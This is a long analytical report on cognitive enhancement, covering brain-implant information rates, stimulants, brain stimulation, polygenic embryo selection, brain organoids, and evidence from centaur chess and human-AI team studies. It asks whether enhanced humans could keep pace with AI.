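The most useful evidence about daily life comes from a man with ALS who used a University of California, Davis implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and produced over 180,000 sentences. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that the man works full time with it. In September, Paradromics (2026) announced that its first participant, a woman in Michigan with motor neuron disease, had answered open-ended questions in her own words and talked to her grandchildren on the phone.

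English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. At five characters to a word, the speech implant's 75 words a minute comes to roughly 6 bits per second, which is slower than the cursor record. Other methods put natural speech at about 39 bits per second, some three times what the one-bit rule gives for a narrator reading aloud. A two- or threefold difference between figures from different methods may therefore not reflect a real difference in speed.

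### Two hundred bits per second, in sheep

Paradromics has published a rate of more than 200 bits per second, measured in sheep, which it compares with the much lower figures from Neuralink's human trial. Its researchers played sequences of tones to the animals, recorded from the part of the cortex that handles hearing, and used software to predict which tones had played. They then calculated how much information the predictions carried about the real sequence.

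This is a sensible way to test hardware before putting it into people. It shows that the implant can read a lot of information from the cortex with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and the company has since reported stable recordings in two sheep for more than four years. But the sheep only listened to tones they had not chosen, so the 200 bits measure what they heard, while Neuralink's 11.32 bits measure decisions that a person made. Comparing the two figures directly makes the human trial look slow for a reason that has little to do with its electrodes.

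In the same experiment, Paradromics found that the rate kept rising as it used more electrodes, up to all 420. That is good evidence that more electrodes give a better reading of what the cortex is doing. But whether they would let a person say more depends on how much she has to say each second.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate that nearly every kind of human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their first example is a good typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. At one bit per character, that is 10 bits per second. Her yawns and the force of her keystrokes don't count because they don't affect the text.

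Zheng and Meister argue that people take in information slowly even when their fingers are not the limit. They cite a competitor who studied a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in that time, or nearly 12 per second, with hardly any movement. Memory champions take in between 5 and 18 bits per second. The highest rates in the survey, for recognizing objects and for reading, are between about 28 and 50 bits per second.

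The eyes and other senses gather roughly a billion bits per second, a hundred million times more than a person can act on. Zheng and Meister don't claim to know why the brain discards so much. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through Neuralink at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could just use a telephone. They think people overestimate their inner lives because they could have any of a thousand thoughts in the next second, which feels like having them all.

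Matt Angle heads Paradromics, which sells high-capacity implants, but in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* he mostly accepts the figures, though he uses a range of 10 to 50 bits per second. He calculates that an interface with complete access to a person's brain could send everything she wants to do over a 1959 telephone modem. He adds that describing a body's posture, even crudely, takes about 465 bits per second, so the body can do more than the mind can direct, which is the reverse of Musk's view that slow thumbs hold back a fast mind.

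Almost all the measurements behind the estimate come from people using their natural bodies, and Jiang, a biomedical engineer, allows that a faster stream of plans might exist behind the behaviour. Implants could eventually test this. *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026) describes a cursor, demonstrated by Neuralink, that jumps straight to the target the user has in mind. If people are limited by moving the cursor, users of this mode should soon far outperform the best mouse users, but if they are limited by choosing the target, their scores should level off somewhere in the tens of bits. The results so far fit Zheng and Meister's account, but they would also fit an interface that is still poor, since 1,024 electrodes read so little of the brain.

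### More electrodes and more to say

Jiang separates three things that people call bandwidth: the raw data a device records, the brain activity that software can recognize in that data, and what the person actually selects and expresses. The N1 collects about 200 million bits per second and can send about a million over Bluetooth, but it lets its user make choices at around ten bits per second.

The large numbers are useful because richer recordings make decoding more accurate and more stable. They help most when the signal is poor, as with today's implants. Angle compares this to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the plate is only a few characters long. Jiang expects real gains at first and smaller ones later, because better recording doesn't help a person form the next intention any faster.

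Jiang adds selection to the argument. Suppose a woman is answering an irritating email from her boss. Her language areas may prepare several replies, including some she would never send. An interface that transmitted them all would have a higher data rate, but this would hardly help her. She would still have to pick the reply she is willing to stand behind, which takes time however good the electrodes are. The unsent replies would also be stored on someone's computer, so it matters who controls the device.

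Shared context is an easier way to get more out of ten bits. Jiang notes that a short sentence can convey a great deal between people who share a history, because the listener fills in the rest. An AI that knows its user's projects and habits could act on a few words in the same way. Much of the benefit that Musk expects from bandwidth could therefore come from an AI that is better at guessing what its user means, and a keyboard is enough for that.

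### Screens, thoughts and skills

A brain-computer interface could also be used to put information into the brain. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, points out that screens already bring information from the internet into the brain, and that the visual system is good at absorbing words. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development stopped. To beat reading, an interface would have to connect new material with what the user already believes and knows how to do, and nobody has worked out the "data format" in which the brain stores these.

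Zheng and Meister's figures support this. They put reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, several times the rate of typing, and the eye can deliver millions of times more than that. Even without sleeping, a person taking in ten bits per second would absorb less than four gigabytes in a hundred years. People lack the capacity to absorb more, and an interface that adds another input to the brain wouldn't supply it.

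The best reply is that words are a narrow format at any speed. Angle describes a fairground game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and into the right hoop for a dog. The choice involves only one bit of information, but hardly anyone would accept having a voice say "cat" and a robot throw the ball instead. Angle suggests that fairly little data could produce a rich experience if it entered at some stage of processing between the senses and the final decision. This is a strong argument for giving a blind person something better than a spoken description. But seeing the Grand Canyon more vividly doesn't make anyone better at geology, so the argument is weaker for someone who wants to keep pace with AI.

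DJ Seo, Neuralink's president, has a more ambitious version. The two halves of the brain communicate through the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 300 million fibres, yet we each feel like one person. Seo raised the possibility that a link with about that many connections might join a mind to something outside it. This would take roughly 200,000 times as many electrodes as the N1 has. Another weakness of the analogy is that the two halves of a brain grow up together in one body and spend a lifetime learning to use each other's signals. An AI and an adult brain would start with no shared code, although long enough training might give them one.

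An interface that wrote skills directly into the brain would bypass the screen. Jiang doubts that this can work for physical skills. A pianist's ability depends on her fingers, her hearing and years of correcting mistakes, so copying her cortical activity into a beginner with different hands wouldn't produce a pianist. Stimulation might still speed up practice by giving better feedback.

Mathematics and law are a different case, and Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write facts or abstract concepts. If it could, the argument about screens would fail, because a student spends most of her time with a textbook understanding the words, not seeing them. But this would require knowing how a brain stores a concept, and how one particular student's brain would store it. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if scientists began to work this out, AI researchers might use the partial understanding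 before the biologists had finished.

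## Drugs, brain stimulation and genetic selection

Drugs, brain stimulation and genetic selection aim to make the brain itself work better, whereas a brain-computer interface mainly connects it to something else. Researchers usually report the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. One standard deviation on an IQ test is 15 points. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

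### Stimulants and modafinil

Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, slows the reabsorption of dopamine, a chemical messenger between neurons. Dextroamphetamine does the same and makes neurons release more dopamine. Modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, affects dopamine and several other messengers, and pharmacologists understand it less well. All three act within a few hours and wear off within about a day.

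In 2020 Roberts and colleagues pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of methylphenidate, modafinil and dextroamphetamine in healthy, rested adults. Methylphenidate improved cognitive performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall, and by about 0.4 in recall and sustained attention. Modafinil improved it by 0.12, and dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect.

Older reviews are less consistent. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites a meta-analysis by Repantis and colleagues that found an effect size of 1.4 for methylphenidate, enough to lift an average person above nine in ten people. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* reports more modest findings from the same team, with some effect on memory and no significant improvement in attention or executive function (planning and self-control). The larger and later analysis is the better guide.

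Stimulants may help partly by making tired people alert. According to *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*, they help more when volunteers are short of sleep. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training. Drugs may also feel more effective than they are. In the trial behind *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, the drug had no effect on thinking but improved the volunteers' sense of wellbeing. Many of them scored close to the maximum on the attention tests, so an improvement would have been hard to see.

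*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) avoided that problem by giving 40 people a much harder task. Each puzzle offered items of different weights and values, and the player had to find the most valuable combination that stayed under a weight limit. The number of combinations grows so quickly with the number of items that trying them all soon becomes impractical, as it does when planning a delivery route. At each of four sessions, held at least a week apart, participants took a placebo or one of the three drugs without knowing which, then attempted eight puzzles twice each.

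The drugs made people try harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. But they didn't find the best combination more often, and the average value of their answers fell slightly. Each move also achieved less on all three drugs, about as much less as if the puzzles had been 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4.

Players who gained the most from each move on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker players tended to rise above it. Bowman and colleagues attribute this to less systematic play. On the drugs, participants' first full selections were more random and overlapped less with the best answer.

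This was a single experiment, with single doses at the high end of what doctors prescribe, on a puzzle where random searching works badly. Stimulants have helped a little in other tasks, where trying things at random can work. But if the result extends to other hard problems, the drugs would do least for the people who are already best at solving them.

### Electrical and magnetic stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes one or two milliamps between electrodes on the scalp. This current is too weak to make neurons fire, but it may make them slightly more likely to fire. Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses a coil held against the head, and its changing magnetic field induces a current strong enough to make neurons fire in the cortex underneath.

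In 2015, Horvath, Forte and Carter pooled studies of healthy adults who had received a single session of direct current stimulation. They ran 59 analyses and found no significant effect in any. Critics objected that many of the analyses combined too few small studies to detect a modest benefit. That complaint is fair, and a modest benefit remains possible, but nobody has shown it to be reliable.

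Several days of stimulation may do more, although the results conflict. Wang and colleagues reported in 2014 that five days of magnetic stimulation improved healthy adults' memory for words paired with faces. Hendrikse and colleagues gave a similar course in 2020 and found changes in how brain regions worked together, but no improvement in that kind of memory. In 2022 Grover and colleagues applied alternating current for 20 minutes daily for four consecutive days to people aged 65 to 88, whose memory improved for at least a month. That could matter a great deal for ageing, but it is weak evidence that stimulation would help healthy thirty-year-olds.

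### Choosing among embryos

Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny influence on intelligence. Researchers compare the genomes and intelligence test results of hundreds of thousands of people to estimate how strongly each variant is associated with higher scores. Adding up these estimates for one genome gives its polygenic score. Parents who conceive by in vitro fertilization (IVF) can have a few cells from each embryo tested and transfer the embryo with the highest polygenic score. Selection doesn't alter DNA. The parents could have had the same child without it, but it improves their odds of having a more intelligent one.

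The average gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is

expected gain = i(n) × r × σ

The first term, i(n), is how far the best of n embryos lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

The second term, r, is the predictor's accuracy, measured as the correlation between the polygenic score and IQ. This is the square root of the share of variation in IQ that the score explains. It has to be measured within families. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* explains that scores for cognitive traits owe much of their accuracy to differences between families, such as ancestry and upbringing. Siblings share their ancestry and upbringing, so these differences don't help in choosing between embryos.

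The third term, σ, is the spread between siblings. In the model from *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019), half of the variance in polygenic scores is between siblings. For IQ, that makes σ equal to 15 ÷ √2, or about 10.6 points.

One of the most accurate predictors so far comes from Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the model it presented in September 2026 explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability among family members. That makes r equal to √0.19, or 0.44, and for ten embryos

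1.54 × 0.44 × 10.6 ≈ 7 IQ points

Nucleus's own figure for the benefit is 7.2 points. It also gives a figure of 14.3 points, but that is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos. Parents who chose at random would, on average, get an embryo with an average score, so the larger figure makes the benefit look twice as big as it is.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points. They took the genetic spread between siblings to be 7.5 points and assumed that selection could act on all of it. In the formula, this corresponds to a score that explains half of all variation in IQ, and no predictor comes close to that. *Embryo selection*, which extends their work, estimated that predictors based on common variants could add at most 9 points, and that the best score of 2016 would add about 3. Karavani and colleagues also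 got about 3 points in 2019, using a score that explained 4.3% of the variation.

Karavani and colleagues pointed out that quadrupling the explained variation would double the gain, because accuracy rises with the square root of that variation. Estimates based on real predictors have since roughly doubled, from 3 points to about 7 in ten years. They would have to rise by more than another 50% to reach the 2014 figure.

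Even 7 points may be too high. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, published in the genetics newsletter The Infinitesimal, argued that such predictors could never explain more than 14% of the variation within families, which would cap the gain at about 6 points. The difference may come from how researchers measure intelligence. UK Biobank, the British health database behind much of this research, used a 13-question quiz, and people who take it twice often get different results. A genetic predictor can therefore predict underlying ability better than it predicts a single quiz result. A rival company's predictor correlated 0.36 with the quiz results of 4,642 pairs of siblings, and 0.46 after a correction for this noise. For ten embryos, the correction raises the estimated gain from 5.8 points to 7.4. It is a reasonable correction, since parents care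 about ability rather than quiz results, but it assumes that the noise is unrelated to genes. Six or seven points seems a fair estimate.

Individual children will vary widely around that average. By Karavani and colleagues' formula, a score that explains 19% of the variation in IQ still leaves a 95% range of about 26 points either side of the prediction, compared with 29 points without a score. They also checked height, which scores predict better than IQ, in families with an average of ten grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families. The Infinitesimal notes that a person who takes an IQ test twice within a month typically gets results 8 points apart. A gain of 7 points would therefore be hard to notice in one child, though it would be clear in the average of a thousand children.

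Most couples would gain less. A typical IVF cycle yields about five usable embryos, which reduces the gain to 5.4 points. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* adds that some embryos that look viable never lead to a birth. The number of usable embryos also falls with the mother's age. The scores are less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the data come from Europeans. Parents who also select for height or health give up some of the gain in IQ.

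More embryos would help, but each additional one would add less. The formula gives between 11 and 12 points with a hundred embryos and about 15 with a thousand. Ordinary IVF cannot produce that many. According to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that tests embryos, therefore puts his hopes in growing eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory.

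All these gains are calculated estimates. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, notes that most of the evidence on polygenic screening comes from modelling rather than clinical outcomes. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that the evidence was too weak for clinics to offer the screening. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog found that the embryo-testing company Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. The company is appealing the finding. Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026) describes scientists as divided. Parents can still buy the tests. In December, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported that Nucleus sells predictions that include intelligence.

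Nobody will be able to check the predictions against adult IQ for a long time. Nucleus opened its embryo service in June 2025, so the first child from an embryo chosen with it would now be about nine months old. A couple who transfer an embryo this month can expect a birth in late summer 2027, and the child would turn twenty in 2047. Better predictors would increase the gain for children conceived later, but would not shorten the wait or help anyone already born.

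### Editing adult brains and adding tissue

Gene editing could in principle help people who are already alive. But each variant has such a small effect that a treatment would have to change hundreds of them, in a large share of the brain's billions of neurons. Merge Labs has not yet solved a simpler version of this delivery problem for its proteins. Some of the variants probably act while the brain is forming, and changing those in an adult would come too late. Anomaly thinks that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away" even in reproduction, where the editor has to reach only an embryo's few cells.

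Another proposal is to add brain tissue. Scientists can already grow brain organoids, small clusters of brain cells, from stem cells. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares joining organoids to a person's brain with using a brain-computer interface. In Kitamura's model, an interface eventually stops helping people make their own decisions, because those decisions have to pass through the brain, which can exchange only so much information with a machine. Extra brain tissue raises that limit, but it could harm the person's sense of identity, and this risk grows with the size of the organoid. Kitamura therefore favours combining the two, which reaches the same total capacity with less added tissue.

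The limit on interfaces is plausible, given Zheng and Meister's estimate of ten bits per second. The claim that organoids have no such limit is an assumption. In the model, capacity grows with the size and number of organoids, given advanced enough engineering, but there are no measurements, units or dates. Kitamura leaves the problem of integrating organoids into a human brain to future research. Even a well-connected organoid would start with no knowledge and might need years of learning to become useful.

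| Route | Gain in healthy people | Delay | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | About 0.2 standard deviations on laboratory tests; less achieved per move on hard puzzles | Hours; wears off within a day | Moderate: many placebo-controlled trials, but few on demanding work |
| Modafinil | About 0.1 standard deviations; same drop on hard puzzles | Hours; wears off within about a day | Moderate |
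| Dextroamphetamine | None detectable overall; same drop on hard puzzles | Hours; wears off within a day | Moderate, from fewer trials |
| One session of direct current stimulation | None reliable | Minutes | Moderate; critics dispute the pooling |
| Several days of stimulation | Better memory in some trials, no change in others | Days | Weak: results conflict |
| Embryo selection, best of ten | 6 to 7 IQ points on average (0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations) | About 20 years | Moderate for the calculation; no data from selected children |
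| Gene editing in adults | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Brain organoids | Unknown | Unknown | None: a theoretical model only |

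## Whether enhanced humans could keep up with AI

The enhancements available in 2026 offer healthy people modest gains at best, though later ones may offer more. According to the futility objection, even later enhancements would fail to keep pace with AI, because AI improves much faster than people can. Three arguments support the objection. The first is that an enhancement raises a person's ability once, while AI keeps improving. The second is that developers can copy and redesign software but not a brain. The third, dilution, applies to people who merge with AI and so improve whenever it does. Their own brains would contribute a smaller and smaller share of what the merged mind can do.

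### The time a boost buys

Suppose a translator still works more cheaply than any AI of the same quality, but the AI's cost falls by a factor of g every year. One day it will undercut her. If an enhancement makes her k times as productive, the AI's cost has to fall by a further factor of k before that happens. In t years it falls by a factor of gᵗ, so the enhancement delays the day by

time bought = ln(k) / ln(g)

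years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give a value for g. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, they tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025 an OpenAI model needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on an exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for four hundredths of a cent. Across the five tests, the cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. For a tenfold boost, that gives

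ln(10) / ln(13) = 2.30 / 2.56 ≈ 0.9 years

or about eleven months. A doubling buys about three months. The logarithm makes large boosts disappointing too, because squaring the boost only doubles the time. A hundredfold boost would last less than two years.

The 13-fold figure is an average. When AI first reaches a level of performance, the cost of that level falls about 75-fold a year, and two years later it falls about 4.7-fold. The time a boost buys therefore depends on how long AI has been able to do the work:

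| Boost to the person | Cost falls 4.7-fold a year | Cost falls 13-fold a year | Cost falls 75-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| Tenfold | 18 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| Hundredfold | 36 months | 22 months | 13 months |

The conclusion is much the same if AI costs fall more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what AI models cost to run, cites an estimate that the cost of solving problems from one mathematics contest fell only 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold boost would keep a person competitive for nearly two more years, but no drug or implant so far comes close to even doubling what a healthy person can do. The boost also has to come early enough. If the AI undercut the translator two years before her operation, a tenfold boost that delayed that date by about eleven months would still leave her too expensive.

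These figures measure how cheaply AI can do things it could already do, not the most it can do, so they don't apply to a person whose work no AI can do at any price. Epoch AI tracks ability with an index that combines many tests, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Because the score rises by a steady number of points rather than multiplying, a "tenfold boost" has no meaning on this scale. Nobody has measured how many points an enhancement adds, so there is no way to calculate how much longer it would let a person keep up with AI.

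Test scores also overstate what AI can do in a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, according to its *Our latest work*. None met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the index. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. A reader of their article added that finished work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve it, and that these costs probably fall much more slowly. This seems right, so the translator probably has longer than the formula suggests. But a doubling would last even a few years only if the formula were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

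### Cyborg horses

The speed argument takes the rate of AI progress as given, while the engineering argument gives reasons why AI should progress faster than humans and might continue to do so.

An AI company can run an improved model on thousands of machines the same day, while a surgeon with an improved implant has to operate on each patient. In *Scientific American*, Kurzweil pointed out that if he learns French, he can't download it to anyone else, whereas a machine could pass on what it had learned to billions of others. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes an estimate that up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, if they run on cheap models. Developers can also use more hardware. The computing power used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count. The skull limits the size of the brain, and Kurzweil puts the connections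 between neurons at about 200 operations a second, at least a million times slower than electronics.

On the companion site to their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses. With enough technology, someone could presumably build a horse that kept up with the fastest racing car. But nobody could have built one with the technology of 1908, when Ford's Model T went on sale, even by starting twenty years earlier. Engineers learn to build a car long before they know enough to rebuild a horse that well. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people will likewise learn to build AI long before they can enhance humans to match it. They add that if a person could one day control ten computers by thought, an AI could control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

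The comparison is a persuasive reason to expect powerful AI before greatly enhanced humans, since building a new machine is usually easier than rebuilding an animal that has to stay alive during the work. The evidence on implants and genes fits this. AI has gone from weak to very strong, while the cursor speeds achieved with implants have improved only slightly.

The horse analogy is less persuasive about the consequences of falling behind. Riders in 1908 didn't need faster horses because they could buy cars. People are the horses in the analogy, but if AI stays under human control, they are also the riders, and falling behind AI is no more of a disaster for them than being slower than a car. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect AI to stay under human control, but that is a separate argument from the analogy.

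Advocates of merging will notice that the comparison overlooks upgrades, since a cyborg horse could have its engine replaced every year. If the machine part of a person improved as fast as AI, the speed and engineering arguments would lose much of their force. It would then matter whether the biological part still contributed anything.

### What the human part contributes

Kurzweil's own projections raise the dilution problem. In *The Singularity Is Near* he says that nonbiological intelligence doubles in capability every year while biological intelligence is "essentially fixed in capacity". Suppose the two halves of a merged mind start out equal. After t years of doubling, the biological half supplies

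human share = 1 / (1 + 2ᵗ)

of the total. That is less than a thousandth after ten years, about a millionth after twenty and about a billionth after thirty. Kurzweil (2007) estimated that all human brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations a second and would still do so fifty years later. He expected most of the activity "in our brains" to be non-biological by the 2030s or 2040s.

Kurzweil doesn't regard this as a loss. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him saying that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. By his own numbers, though, nearly all of the increase would occur outside the original person. It is hard to see how the person, rather than the technology attached to her, would have kept pace.

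One answer is that calculations are the wrong thing to count. A pilot supplies almost none of an airliner's power and still decides where it lands. Coey (2026) gives an economic version. Divide work into a task A that AI can do and a bottleneck task B that it can't, and suppose that each unit of output needs one unit of both:

output = min(A, B)

If output requires both task A and task B, and AI makes A almost free, then output depends entirely on B and the people who do B become more valuable. In this model, a person might supply a billionth of the computation and still be indispensable. But the model assumes that AI can't do B. A 2017 article in The Conversation, replying to Musk, argued that people might fill gaps in a brain-machine system for a while, but that there would be less reason to include them as the machines improved.

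### Centaurs

Chess is a useful example because people and programs have worked together at it for nearly thirty years. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a program. Eight large "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 allowed any computer help. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that teams of people and programs, known as centaurs, did better than the best humans and the best machines alone. Players said they had learned where they were stronger than their program, even though it was superhuman overall.

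The results from actual games are more mixed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a stronger program from 2013 to grade 850 centaur performances and about as many by programs playing alone in the same years. Centaurs had 85 of the 100 best scores for matching the later program's preferred moves. But when the study measured how much their mistakes worsened their positions, they did slightly worse than the programs. Centaurs had an advantage, but it was narrower than the popular story suggests.

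Coey puts the end of this period at around 2014. The clearest record of what happened afterwards comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows programs, so every game at the top is one centaur against another. The winner of its *World Championship 24 Final*, which began in 2009, had six wins and ten draws. The winner of its *World Championship 29 Final*, which began in 2015, had three wins and 13 draws. Jon Edwards needed only two wins, with 14 draws, to take the title in the final that began in 2020. The Spectator reports that one of those wins came from what must have been a clerical error by his opponent, and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Without that player's games and the clerical error, the other 120 games in the final produced one ordinary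 win.

Edwards (2023) describes his own experience of the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move, which he found himself and confirmed with a program. Computers had overlooked it because at first glance it seems to lose a piece. Then programs built on neural networks, which learn to judge positions, replaced the older kind within about two years. Edwards thought the main hope left for a human was to manoeuvre in positions with locked pawns for longer than the program could foresee. He tried this in the world final, but it took 37 moves to make his opponent advance one pawn to the square he wanted. The rest of the plan would have taken more than the fifty moves allowed without a capture or a pawn move, so he settled for a draw.

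These draws don't quite prove that the human contributes nothing. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play perfectly, so it is hard for anyone to win when both use near-perfect programs. Medicine and engineering have no such limit, and people might keep contributing there for longer. But if the players in the final had regularly found good moves that the other side's program missed, they would have won more games.

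Shoresh's own experiment suggests that a weaker partner can still be useful. He paired a strong chess program with a much weaker one trained to play like a human, and had a manager decide which should choose each move. In principle, combining them offered a large gain if the manager knew when to let the weaker program choose. However, the best manager was another neural network, which did better than a human chess expert's rules.

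Programming may now be where chess was in 2005, with an engineer and an AI working better together than either does alone. Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also uses the word "centaur" for this phase, but thinks it may be "very brief", perhaps only a few years.

### Teams outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides evidence beyond chess from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, and the full set gave 370 comparisons. The differences are in standard deviations, the same unit as for drugs and stimulation.

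On average, the human-AI teams did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (effect size 0.23). Vaccaro and colleagues call the first result "human augmentation" and reserve "synergy" for teams that beat both, so they found augmentation but no synergy. Someone who wanted only the best result in these experiments would, on average, have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

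The average hides a sharp split. Where the person was better than the AI, the team beat both of them, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the team fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments in the collection used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
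| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI and when to overrule it, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the numbers. If it is correct, keeping pace will get harder as AI improves, because AI will outperform people at more tasks, as it did with the hotel reviews.

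The type of task also mattered. Teams lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 on open-ended creative work. The gain came from only 34 comparisons and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably wasn't. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work combines parts that people do better and routine parts that AI can fill in. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the human and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. Those teams did slightly better than either the human or the AI alone, but there were too few of them to be sure.

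The AI in that analysis was mostly older than chatbots. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, which writes text and makes images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis, and AI agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction. The results were similar. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, since most researchers never tested the AI on its own, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Teams that divided the work did better on both measures, although this could reflect other features of those experiments.

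Other recent work reports more hopeful results, but its comparisons are limited. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in which teams with AI outperformed both people without AI and individuals with it. The experiment didn't test AI working alone, so it can't show whether people and AI together do better than AI by itself. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) sort recent chess research into 84 groups of studies and make the same criticism of their field.

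*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives another reason a person may add little. A scientist and an AI that learned from the same journals are likely to make the same mistakes, so the scientist's agreement with the AI is weaker evidence than an independent opinion would be. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that where AI is already better than people at decisions with checkable answers, involving people has repeatedly made the results worse, unless the collaboration was carefully designed.

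The people in these studies read the AI's advice on a screen, and an advocate of merging could say that a closer connection would fix the problem. A faster one probably wouldn't, because the people judging hotel reviews already had the AI's answer but couldn't tell when it was wrong. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's confidence or its explanation made no significant difference. The 2026 update did link explanations to larger gains over people working alone, so better communication may help somewhat. But in a merged mind, either the person or the AI still has to make the decision. If the person decides, she will sometimes overrule a good answer, and if the AI decides, the human part no longer contributes.

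The experiments measured only accuracy, speed and quality on tasks that researchers could score, and the 2024 analysis left out tasks that neither humans nor AI can do alone. Such studies rarely test the ability to decide what is worth doing. A person whose mind had merged with an AI might still make those decisions long after she had stopped improving the merged mind's answers.

### Slower AI, faster medicine and lower aims

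The futility objection depends on AI continuing to improve quickly, which may not happen. If the cost of AI fell only 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold boost would offset almost six years of AI progress instead of eleven months. There is reason to expect some slowing eventually, because Epoch AI finds that the cost of training the leading models grows 3.5-fold a year, and no company can increase its spending at that rate forever. But Epoch AI also thinks these trends will probably continue through 2030. Since late 2024, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without the newer "reasoning" training.

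A slowdown also answers only the argument about speed. Developers could still copy an AI that had stopped improving. And if the AI was already better than people at some task, a weaker human partner would still make its results worse.

AI could speed up enhancement research, as OpenAI expects, but it would probably speed up AI research more. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by 2030 the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. Software can test new software overnight, while a brain implant has to stay in someone's head for about a year before anyone knows whether it is safe. The report does expect strong incentives to overcome such bottlenecks.

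Suppose it works anyway, and AI designs a new enhancement every few months. The formula for the time gained from a single boost would then no longer apply. But to keep up with AI on cost, a person would need a 13-fold improvement every year. Neurons can't change that much that often. Only her hardware could, which brings back the problem of dilution.

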